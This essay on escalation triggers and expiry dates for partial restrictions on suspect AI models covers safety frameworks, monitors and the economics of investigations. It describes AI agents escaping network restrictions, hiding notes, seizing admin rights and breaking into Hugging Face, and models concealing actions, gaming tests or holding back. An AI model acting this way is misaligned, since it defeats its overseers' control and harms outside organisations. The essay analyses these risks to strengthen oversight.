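# Escalation triggers and expiry dates for partial restrictions on AI models

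## Partial restrictions on a suspect AI model and why they outlast their purpose

A partial restriction is a limit that an AI developer places on one of its own models while keeping it running in some form. The developer may bar certain customers, cut the model off from the internet, hold back a general release, or stop its own researchers from using the model for sensitive work. Developers usually impose such limits when a model is suspect, meaning there is evidence but not proof that it behaves dangerously or has dangerous abilities. For example, a test might suggest that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, or staff might catch it concealing what it did on a task. Full suspension, the strictest response, stops all use of the model inside and outside the company until somebody decides what to do with it.

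Developers generally impose partial restrictions as temporary measures, to limit a danger while they find out how real it is. But these restrictions don't end on their own. They can stay in place for years, or gradually weaken, without anyone deciding whether the model is safe.

### What a developer can restrict

Most leading models run on computers the developer controls, and customers reach them through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Restrictions depend on that control, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy and later limits are nearly impossible to enforce.

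*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity incident response to catalogue the available tools: limits on who may use a model, how often, with what features and for what purposes, followed by shutdown. It omits the developer's own use of the model, which is a serious gap for a suspect model because, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers increasingly use AI to build AI. With internal use added, the tools form a ladder of five steps.

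| Step | What the developer does | Who still uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Throttling and filtering | Caps the number of requests, filters dangerous outputs, monitors use more closely | Everyone |
| 2. Loss of tools and autonomy | Removes web browsing and calls to other software; stops the model from setting its own sub-goals or carrying out tasks | Everyone, but only for answering questions |
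| 3. Loss of general release | Closes access except to a list of approved customers; bans high-stakes applications | Approved customers and the company's staff |
| 4. Quarantine | Ends customer access and bars staff from using the model for research or coding | The people investigating it |
| 5. Full suspension | Takes the model out of all use until a decision | Nobody |

Quarantine is a separate step because an investigation usually needs a running model. The order of the steps suits cases where the danger is outsiders misusing the model. If the fear is that the model itself might sabotage its developer's research, the limits on internal use should come first. Withdrawing such a model from customers does not address that danger if the company's own engineers keep running it with broad permissions. Google DeepMind takes some account of this. It requires a safety review before large-scale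 internal use, as well as before release, for models that reach its threshold for automating AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Why developers prefer the middle steps

O'Brien and colleagues expect full suspension of a model to break applications that customers have built on it and to send some of those customers to competitors. They add that in some industries the interruption could cause deaths. A targeted restriction avoids much of this harm and keeps revenue coming in. A developer that suspects a model needs to act early and on thin evidence, and a less disruptive measure lets it do so. Full withdrawal used to be easier. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either.

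A partial restriction also gives a developer time to find the cause of a fault, repair the model and check that the repair has not created new faults, which can take months. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that learns a political opposition is using agents built on its model to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except a few safety-critical customers. It tightens its tracking and, because its investigation has identified the culprits, lifts the cap on schedule several months later.

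### How a temporary restriction becomes permanent

Suppose instead that the investigation finds nothing conclusive. The following account of what happens next is inferred from the incentives of the people involved, not from measurements.

The urgency fades first, because a restriction that works prevents more of the incidents that prompted it, and staff move on to the next model. Each month without an incident then looks like evidence that the model was harmless all along, though it may equally be evidence that the restriction is working.

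An investigation of a suspect model will probably end without establishing whether the model is dangerous. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) write in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that lacked the ability in the test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further enhancement. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it used to be because, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

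Customers who lost access to the model find a substitute and stop complaining. Those who kept it build more on top of it, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to worsen as more people adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses. Tightening the restrictions therefore becomes more disruptive every month. Loosening them would require somebody to vouch for the model when the evidence doesn't support doing so, while leaving them in place adds no expense that shows up in a budget.

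All this would matter less if someone had to decide anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give away control of AI "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to say no. An open-ended investigation fits that description fairly well. The safety team waits for evidence, the product team waits for the safety team, and the chief executive waits for a recommendation. O'Brien and colleagues leave it as a question for future research what a company should do about a risk that it cannot resolve and does not expect to resolve for a long time.

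One might reply that a stalled restriction does no harm, since the model is at least still restricted. But a fixed limit does not give fixed protection. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the expected yearly harm from misuse of an AI model under a given release condition *r* as

E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

Here E[H] is the expected harm that the model would enable if the public had API access, and s_r is a multiplier for exposure. It equals 1 for public API access, falls below 1 when the developer screens users, and can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the weights. Restricting customers lowers s_r but does not change E[H], which can grow as people find better ways to prompt the model, equip it with software or combine it with other models. If a list of approved customers cuts s_r to 0.2 (an invented figure) and E[H] then grows fivefold, the restricted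 model is as dangerous as the unrestricted one was on the day the restriction began. O'Brien and colleagues name such improvements to models already in use as one of the two main sources of risk after release. The formula is crude. Anterola and colleagues present the multiplier as a simplifying assumption and apply it to misuse by people, which leaves out anything a model might do on its own inside the company.

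### How a restriction loosens without a decision

Restrictions can also fail in the opposite way, by being loosened little by little. A large customer is granted an exception, or an internal team gets the model's tools back for one project. Engineers relax a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, which is often sensible, since staff who see constant false alarms learn to ignore the real ones. Contracts can add to the pressure. If a developer has guaranteed customers a minimum of uptime, every week of restriction may put it in breach. O'Brien and colleagues advise writing exceptions into such contracts so that developers are not pressured to return a dangerous model to service.

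Each of these changes is small and has a reason, but none establishes that the model is safe. After a year the model may be back on step 1 without anyone having addressed the original evidence. Managers can easily miss this because the restriction still exists on paper. A new version of the model can have the same effect immediately if the limits name only the old version and the new one keeps whatever caused the concern.

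### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

The natural place for a remedy is in the public promises developers already make about dangerous models. Developers publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025.

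The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky wrote the fullest early account of the idea in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and credits the term to an earlier paper. Before the primer appeared, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had also called on companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments that were open to independent scrutiny.

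Karnofsky gives an example of an if-then promise about weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a tripwire, which a model crosses when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines that this person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model until it can. Because tests are imprecise, the promise can include a buffer, so that it takes effect when results show the model getting near the tripwire. Much of the appeal is political, because people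 who disagree about whether such models are imminent can still agree on what should happen if one arrives.

METR's comparison covers twelve frameworks in force at the start of 2026. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Some include a step or two of escalating restrictions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, either limits a model with an identified risk to authorised users or withholds it, depending on the use. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, since replaced, allowed interim measures such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model on certain subjects. If these measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model.

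The nine common elements that METR identified do not include a limit on how long interim measures may last. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an early brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls for firms to restrict a model that lacks effective safeguards until they have developed them. But it says only that a framework "may" include criteria for judging when the model is safe again.

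Legislators are now turning safety frameworks into legal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and other states. Some of the new rules require regular reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Regular reporting does not force a decision about a restricted model. The Code also lets a signatory proceed with a model only after judging its risks acceptable, but a developer could presumably make that judgement with the partial restriction in place and leave the original suspicion unresolved.

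### The five parts of a complete commitment

An if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky describes specifies when a developer must start restricting a model. If the model is already restricted, the commitment also needs to specify what happens as time passes and how the restrictions can end. A complete commitment has five parts.

1. The escalation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that moves the restriction to a stricter step. It might be a second incident of the same kind or a test score above a stated line. Without one, fresh bad news goes into the investigation file and the model stays where it is.
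2. The deadline, or expiry date, is the day on which the restriction can no longer continue without a fresh decision.
3. The default at expiry governs what happens if that day passes and nobody has decided. The restriction can lapse, renew or tighten. Automatic renewal recreates the permanent half-measure, and automatic lapse rewards whoever wants the model back and can stall the inquiry. If the restriction tightens, the people who want to keep using the model have a reason to get the question answered.
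4. The exit test is the evidence that the developer must show before lifting the restriction. Writing it down before the results come in stops the company from choosing whichever test the model happens to pass.
5. The amendment rule fixes who may change the other four parts, and how. A deadline means little if the people it binds can move it the day before.

Under a complete promise, an imaginary model on step 3 might stay there for 90 days. It would move to step 4 immediately if monitors caught it concealing its actions again, or on day 90 if the head of safety had not signed a decision by then. It would return to general release only after outside testers, working under agreed conditions, had failed to reproduce the behaviour. Only the board could change these terms, and it would have to publish its reasons.

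Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard for any company that claims to have its AI under control. They ask for an identifiable owner for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. The owner and the tested stop are worth adding to the five parts. Naming an owner makes it harder for a committee to diffuse responsibility for the decision. And a company that has never rehearsed the move from step 3 to step 4 does not know whether its customers' backup systems work, so it may hesitate when the trigger is met.

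A lasting partial restriction is sometimes the right outcome. A model that is good at finding software flaws could be valuable to vetted defenders but too risky for the public. OpenAI's first framework, which Karnofsky quotes, counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard in its own right. When evidence cannot settle whether a model is safe to release, a partial restriction may be better than suspension, which gives up real benefits, or full release, which takes a real risk. This kind of restriction differs from a stalled one because a named person has reviewed the evidence, judged the remaining risk acceptable under that restriction, and set a date for another review. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the company record the decision before acting on it, along with who challenged it and whether the challenge changed anything.

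## Choosing the facts that tighten a restriction

Stock exchanges already use something like an escalation trigger. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, they stop trading when prices cross a level chosen in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Everyone in a market sees the same price at the same moment, but facts about an AI model mostly emerge inside the company that built it, and staff who want to keep using the model may influence whether anyone records those facts.

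Five kinds of fact can serve as triggers.

| Trigger | Who sees it first | How people can dispute it | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score: the model passes a set mark on a test of a dangerous skill | The developer's evaluation team or a hired tester | The test does not resemble real misuse, or the mark is too low | Test the model with weak prompts and few tools |
| Observed behaviour: the model conceals, cheats or exceeds its permissions | Engineers reading logs, or an automated monitor | The model was confused, or the setting was artificial | Leave monitors off where trouble is likely |
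| Incident: the model causes harm, or nearly does | Often the victim | Poor security or human error was to blame | Class the event as minor, or avoid looking for others |
| Failed safeguard: a filter or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) lets through what it should stop | Security staff, hired attackers, or users who share a bypass | Staff have fixed the hole, so the failure is over | Test the safeguard gently, or log the repair as routine maintenance |
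| Passing of time: a set number of days goes by | Anyone with a calendar | The clock started later than critics think | Restart the clock with a new model version |

Capability scores are available earliest, often before release, and most frameworks rely on them, but they are less objective than they look. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests. A score can be too high because the model found the answer key, or too low because it held back. Many frameworks also lack numerical thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that eight of twelve developers had next to no quantitative thresholds for risk. A typical framework uses the term "meaningful uplift" for an attacker without defining how much that is. Once a model is restricted, its score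 will probably change only when someone retests it with better prompts or tools, so a trigger based on scores needs a retesting schedule.

Observed behaviour is more useful when the worry is what a model does unprompted, because logs can record conduct that no test designer anticipated. Words such as "deceptive" invite arguments about what the model intended. A trigger is easier to apply if it describes an act, such as editing a log, using a password that nobody gave the model, or claiming to have run a test it skipped.

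Incidents are the hardest facts to ignore, but they come late, and a developer can miss its own. After OpenAI disclosed a breach in July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A policy with an incident trigger should therefore require the developer to search its logs regularly. It should also include a check on how the developer grades what it finds, since a manager can avoid the trigger by classing an event as minor.

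A failed safeguard is a useful trigger because it is close to a yes-or-no fact. Developers can establish that a model got out of a sandbox without explaining its motives. They could also set numerical thresholds, such as tightening the restriction if hired attackers get past a filter in more than 1% of attempts. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had set a measurable threshold of this kind.

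The passing of time reveals nothing about the model, but it is the only trigger that works when nobody is looking for evidence.

### Why an early trigger should set off a small step

Any trigger based on evidence will sometimes fire for a harmless model. Suppose that one model in 50 is dangerous, and that a trigger fires for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the trigger. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The trigger fires for 18 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so the chance that a model is dangerous, given that the trigger has fired, is

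P(dangerous | one signal) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

The trigger is informative, since it raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 16%. But if a developer suspended each model after a single trigger, it would suspend more than five safe models for each dangerous one.

Now suppose the developer waits for a second, independent signal with the same error rates:

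P(dangerous | two signals) = (0.02 × 0.9²) / (0.02 × 0.9² + 0.98 × 0.1²) = 0.0162 / 0.026 ≈ 62%

Requiring both signals cuts false alarms from 98 to about 10, but it catches only 81% of dangerous models, because each signal misses a tenth of the dangerous models it checks. Acting on either signal catches 99% of dangerous models but also flags 186 safe ones, so a flagged model has only about a 10% chance of being dangerous.

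How much certainty a developer needs depends on what the step costs. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss that the step would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of taking the step against a safe model, then the step is worth taking when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

After one signal, *L* must be more than about 5.4 times *C*. After two, it need only exceed 0.6 times *C*. Taking away a model's web access for two weeks causes little disruption and easily passes the first test, but withdrawing the model from every customer may not. The first signal should therefore trigger a small, reversible step, and the second a large one. If the possible loss is a catastrophe, however, *L* may be so large that even a 16% chance justifies full suspension, and a commitment about biological weapons, for example, might reasonably go straight to step 5.

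The calculation also depends heavily on the signals being independent. Two tests that share a flaw will tend to fail together, and a model that recognises one test as a test may well recognise the other. Suppose that, among models that set off the first trigger, half of the safe ones and 95% of the dangerous ones also set off the second. A model that sets off both then has only a 26% chance of being dangerous. Using different kinds of evidence helps, because a sandbox failure and a suspicious log entry from ordinary use are less likely to share a cause than two scores from the same evaluation team.

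The large step requires two signals, and nearly a fifth of dangerous models never produce both. If the small first step simply ended after a period without new signals, those models would return to normal use. The rules therefore have to rely partly on elapsed time, because evidence alone is not enough for these models.

### How hard triggers are to word

Even a developer that wants a firm trigger can struggle to define the fact it is worried about. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the company's difficulties with two thresholds.

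The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication, which is roughly the ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it prompts more tests and speeds up work on safeguards, but no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for the stricter standard.

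The same revision removed other precise terms. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a confident figure. These reasons are sensible, but the changes leave more to the company's judgement at the time. One compromise would be to name a test and let the developer replace it, provided the old test stays in force until the new one is ready.

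The second threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and redefined it in April and again in July 2026. A model now meets the threshold if either of two conditions holds:

- The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a large part of the reason, and likely that the trend will accelerate further.

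"Twice the normal rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

The July change settled whether the second condition is met when AI tools double the pace of research but a shortage of chips halves it, so that overall progress looks normal. Anthropic decided that it is not, because the trend might well continue at the same pace and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An outsider would find it even harder to apply, since that means separating the contribution of AI from that of extra staff and computing power. OpenAI has much the same worry, but its threshold is a fivefold speed-up rather than Anthropic's twofold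 one. According to Stelling and colleagues, its framework refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

A commitment about a single suspect model can avoid some of this trouble by using narrower facts. It is easier to check whether a model changed training code without approval than to measure how fast a whole company is progressing. Anthropic suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder consequences, which would also reduce the harm done by false alarms.

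### How developers' escalation procedures scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, for something a framework doesn't mention, to 100%, and phrases like "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

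One criterion is whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, largely for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic, G42 (an AI company in the United Arab Emirates) and xAI scored 50%. OpenAI, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic scored 25%, and Meta 10%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored zero. The median was 25%, slightly above the 18% median for the frameworks as a whole. xAI described its responses to incidents in more detail than most, but left every step to its own discretion. No developer scored above 50% on a separate criterion, which is whether the company has a clear policy for halting development when safeguards fall short.

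The scores have several weaknesses. They measure what companies wrote down, so a company can score zero despite having good private procedures, or score well with a document it ignores. Companies get credit for having a procedure whether or not it would work. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. The scores for Anthropic refer to a version that the company replaced in February 2026. The criterion is also rather lenient for partial restrictions, because a company could score well with a plan for new emergencies but no rule for what happens when a restricted model misbehaves again.

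### Which trigger would have fired in May 2026

OpenAI's 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, offers a test of these ideas. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training runs and cybersecurity evaluations got around their network restrictions and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a report on OpenAI's longer technical account.

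| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed | In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | On-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue |
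| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store, then regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and resumed the evaluations |
| 9–13 July | Broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Were by now targeting OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, began stopping evaluations, linked the two breaches and disclosed its role |

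Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel's brief, report that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The outside investigation does not explain this delay, because OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

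A trigger based on a capability score would probably not have fired in May, when the models were still in training. An incident trigger that required harm to an outsider could not have fired before July. Even then, Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI realized its own agents were involved.

A failed-safeguard trigger would have fired in late May if OpenAI had had one covering any agent that reached the internet from a closed environment. A behaviour trigger could also have fired if it covered unapproved contact between agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the agents' internet access as "unauthorized resource acquisition", one of the institute's indicators of loss of control. The institute was writing about the later breach, but the description fits the events of May equally well.

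The right trigger is easy to pick in hindsight, but it is harder to know how often it would have fired over nothing. OpenAI describes improvised communication between agents during training as rare, although its more severe forms became more common over one training run. Anthropic's four break-ins amount to about one in every 35,000 transcripts, but brief internet access is presumably much more common than break-ins. Even with frequent false alarms, a small step would still have been practical. OpenAI could have cut the software store's connection to the internet for the affected runs while somebody found out what the agents were doing, at the loss of some training time. The breach disrupted training far more, since OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August.

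A trigger also has to reach someone with the authority and the duty to act. The team that noticed the traffic in May knew part of what was happening. The on-call staff in June knew about the message board and judged that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage apparently did not know that the board existed. OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts, so that staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied in June, it might well have stopped the evaluation, but it only pauses an activity and does not restrict the model afterwards.

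That gap mattered in July, when OpenAI treated the outage as a software fault, fixed the software and put the same model back to work. The agents were on the internet again by 8 July, the day the company finished the repair. Under a rule that quarantines a model after a second failure of the same kind, step 4 would have applied the day before the agents first broke into an outside company's systems. But the rule would have worked only if someone was watching, and OpenAI had not switched on its monitors of the models' reasoning for these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

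People disagreed about what kind of event the breach was. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the UN brief, calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But it describes a more serious possibility, that current training methods produce agents that adopt their own goals and hide their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model.

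Both explanations can be true, but a developer that wants the restriction lifted could use the second to argue that better security has solved the problem. OpenAI's own tests give that argument some support, since they showed that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. A trigger that refers to "misalignment" would be held up by this dispute. One that refers to unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would apply regardless of who was to blame, and the investigation could then establish the cause.

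### Retroactive commitments

A developer that finds it has no suitable trigger could write one for next time. Some advocates of a pause in AI development also want it to make a "retroactive" if-then commitment, by working out what it would have promised a few years ago, before the evidence arrived, and keeping that promise now. In 2020, for example, a cautious company might have agreed to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or to fake good behaviour. Models have since done these things, or come close. These advocates conclude that developers should pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think it doesn't matter much whether a model met the exact condition, because the purpose was to act when a system looked potentially dangerous.

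An imagined earlier promise is attractive because it is free of two later influences. People get used to warning signs, so behaviour that would have caused alarm in 2020 may look like an ordinary defect to staff who see it every week. A company also has more to lose from a pause once it has customers.

But past thresholds may have been badly chosen. Anthropic set its replication threshold partly as a placeholder and later judged it too strict, so a retroactive rule would have held the company to an early guess. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Imagined promises are an even weaker basis for a rule, since a critic will imagine a strict promise from 2020 and a developer a lenient one, with no document to settle the disagreement.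 Requiring researchers to agree on safeguards first is also a poor test for lifting a restriction, because they may never agree.

But the company that declares an old threshold mistaken is usually the one that would have to obey it. A narrower version would count only thresholds that a developer had published. If a model crossed one that the company had since dropped, the company would have to tighten the restriction by one step or explain in writing why the threshold was wrong. xAI would have faced this choice in 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework omitted the thresholds.

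## Setting a deadline and the consequence of missing it

A deadline for investigating a suspect model changes little unless the developer loses something by missing it. How much the developer loses depends on whether the restriction renews, lapses or tightens by default when it expires.

Suppose a firm has limited one of its models to approved customers and is losing $1 million a day in sales as a result. Full suspension would cost it $10 million a day. The firm has promised a decision by day 30. Its safety team would normally need 45 days to investigate, but a larger team could do equally good work in 28 days for an extra $20 million. For simplicity, assume the investigation clears the model, the firm then lifts the restriction at once, and the firm considers only money.

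| Default on day 30 | Cost at the normal pace (45 days) | Cost with the larger team (28 days) | What the firm prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew: the restriction continues | 45 × $1m = $45m | 28 × $1m + $20m = $48m | The normal pace |
| Lapse: the restriction ends | 30 × $1m = $30m | $48m | The normal pace, or no investigation at all |
| Tighten: full suspension begins | 30 × $1m + 15 × $10m = $180m | $48m | The larger team |

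### What each default rewards

If the restriction is renewed, the firm does better by waiting than by paying to finish sooner. Finishing 17 days earlier would cost $20 million but save only $17 million, at $1 million a day. The firm still has some reason to finish eventually, but that reason weakens with time. If lost sales fall to $100,000 a day because the excluded customers have found substitutes, another month of delay costs only $3 million.

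A restriction that lapses gives the firm a reason to stall, because the firm pays the same $30 million however slowly it works, even if it never opens an inquiry.

Tightening the restriction is the only consequence that gives the firm a financial reason to hurry, because waiting then costs it $132 million more than hiring the larger team. Suspending the model on day 1 would also make the firm hurry, but even the fast inquiry would then cost $300 million. With the deadline, the fast inquiry costs $48 million, though approved customers keep using a possibly dangerous model for 28 days. The deadline also gives those customers a month's notice that they may lose access, which a trigger based on a sudden incident cannot do.

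Full suspension is a much heavier penalty than this firm needs. The larger team is cheaper whenever the stricter step costs more than $1.2 million a day, since 30 + 15 × 1.2 = 48, so moving one step up the ladder might be enough. But if the normal inquiry would take 32 days, the firm would expect to be only two days late, and the stricter step would have to cost more than $9 million a day to make the larger team the cheaper choice.

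Full suspension would also stop the investigators from running the model, and at the normal pace they would still have 15 days of work left. If they can't finish from saved logs, the default should be quarantine. Quarantine costs the firm nearly as much as full suspension, so the firm still has a reason to meet the deadline.

### Where a restriction should lapse

It makes sense for a restriction to lapse by default when the danger is that whoever imposed it will keep it in place. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislation, suggests letting a government agency act against an imminent catastrophe before winning in court. The agency's order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it, so the agency would have to make its case quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar limit for an outside supervisor placed inside an AI company, who could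 order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

A fixed waiting period also ends automatically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legal speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. The company has begun with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to work on the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), which cites Reuters. The delay itself slows self-improvement, so the wait can end without a verdict on the model. But a restriction on a suspect model exists because of an unanswered question, and the end of a 30-day period does not answer it.

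Under both emergency powers, a missed deadline counts against the party that can cause the delay. In an investigation of a suspect model, that party is usually the developer, because it controls the staff, the logs and the computers.

### Inquiries that close too early

Tightening also has a weakness, because a firm can avoid it by closing an inquiry that has learned very little. Suppose the firm could rerun its standard tests, read a small sample of logs and declare the concern resolved on day 28, for an extra $5 million. This shallow inquiry would cost $28 million + $5 million = $33 million, which is $15 million less than the $48 million for the thorough one, and the firm could still document that it met the deadline.

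A firm is tempted to close the inquiry early even without a deadline, because under renewal a shallow inquiry leaves it $12 million better off than a normal one. Tightening makes the temptation much stronger for a firm that cannot hire a larger team, because closing early would then save it $147 million.

An outsider who can reject the work changes the sums. Assume that the outsider judges the inquiry on day 28 and that, after a rejection, the larger team has to start from nothing and finishes on day 56. A firm caught this way pays $30 million for the restriction, $260 million for 26 days of suspension and $25 million for the two inquiries, or $315 million in all. If *q* is the probability of rejection, the thorough inquiry is cheaper when

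33 × (1 − q) + 315 × q > 48

which holds once *q* is above about 5%. Under renewal, a rejected firm would simply carry on at the normal pace and pay $78 million in total, so *q* would have to exceed 27%. Tightening therefore makes even a fairly weak reviewer effective, provided that the firm expects the suspension to happen. Without a reviewer, *q* is zero and the firm picks the shallow inquiry under either default.

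Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this kind of failure. They warn that a team may declare a review complete and on time without understanding the system, and that completion criteria may be too narrow to cover the main uncertainty.

Anthropic's current policy requires regular Risk Reports on its models, but these reports do not block anything, whatever their findings. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky considers this an advantage because it makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete. The same worry applies to an investigation with a deadline, since investigators who know that an unwelcome finding will cost their employer $10 million a day may write a more comfortable one. But a report with no effect on the model leaves the model where it was, which is the problem the deadline was meant to solve. A better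 answer is to keep the consequence and have someone who doesn't bear the cost judge whether the work is adequate.

The commitment must also define what counts as a decision. Otherwise the firm could renew the restriction on day 29 by announcing that it has decided to keep it for another month. "The evidence is inconclusive" should be an acceptable finding, but it should count as a decision only if an outsider agrees that further work now would not settle the matter and a named person accepts the remaining risk and sets a new date.

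### Anthropic's late evaluation

In one small real case, an AI company missed its own safety deadline and explained why. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods). In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. The policy it published the same day extended the interval to six months.

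Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. It added in the policy's changelog that the three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing more comprehensively and improving their methods. Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

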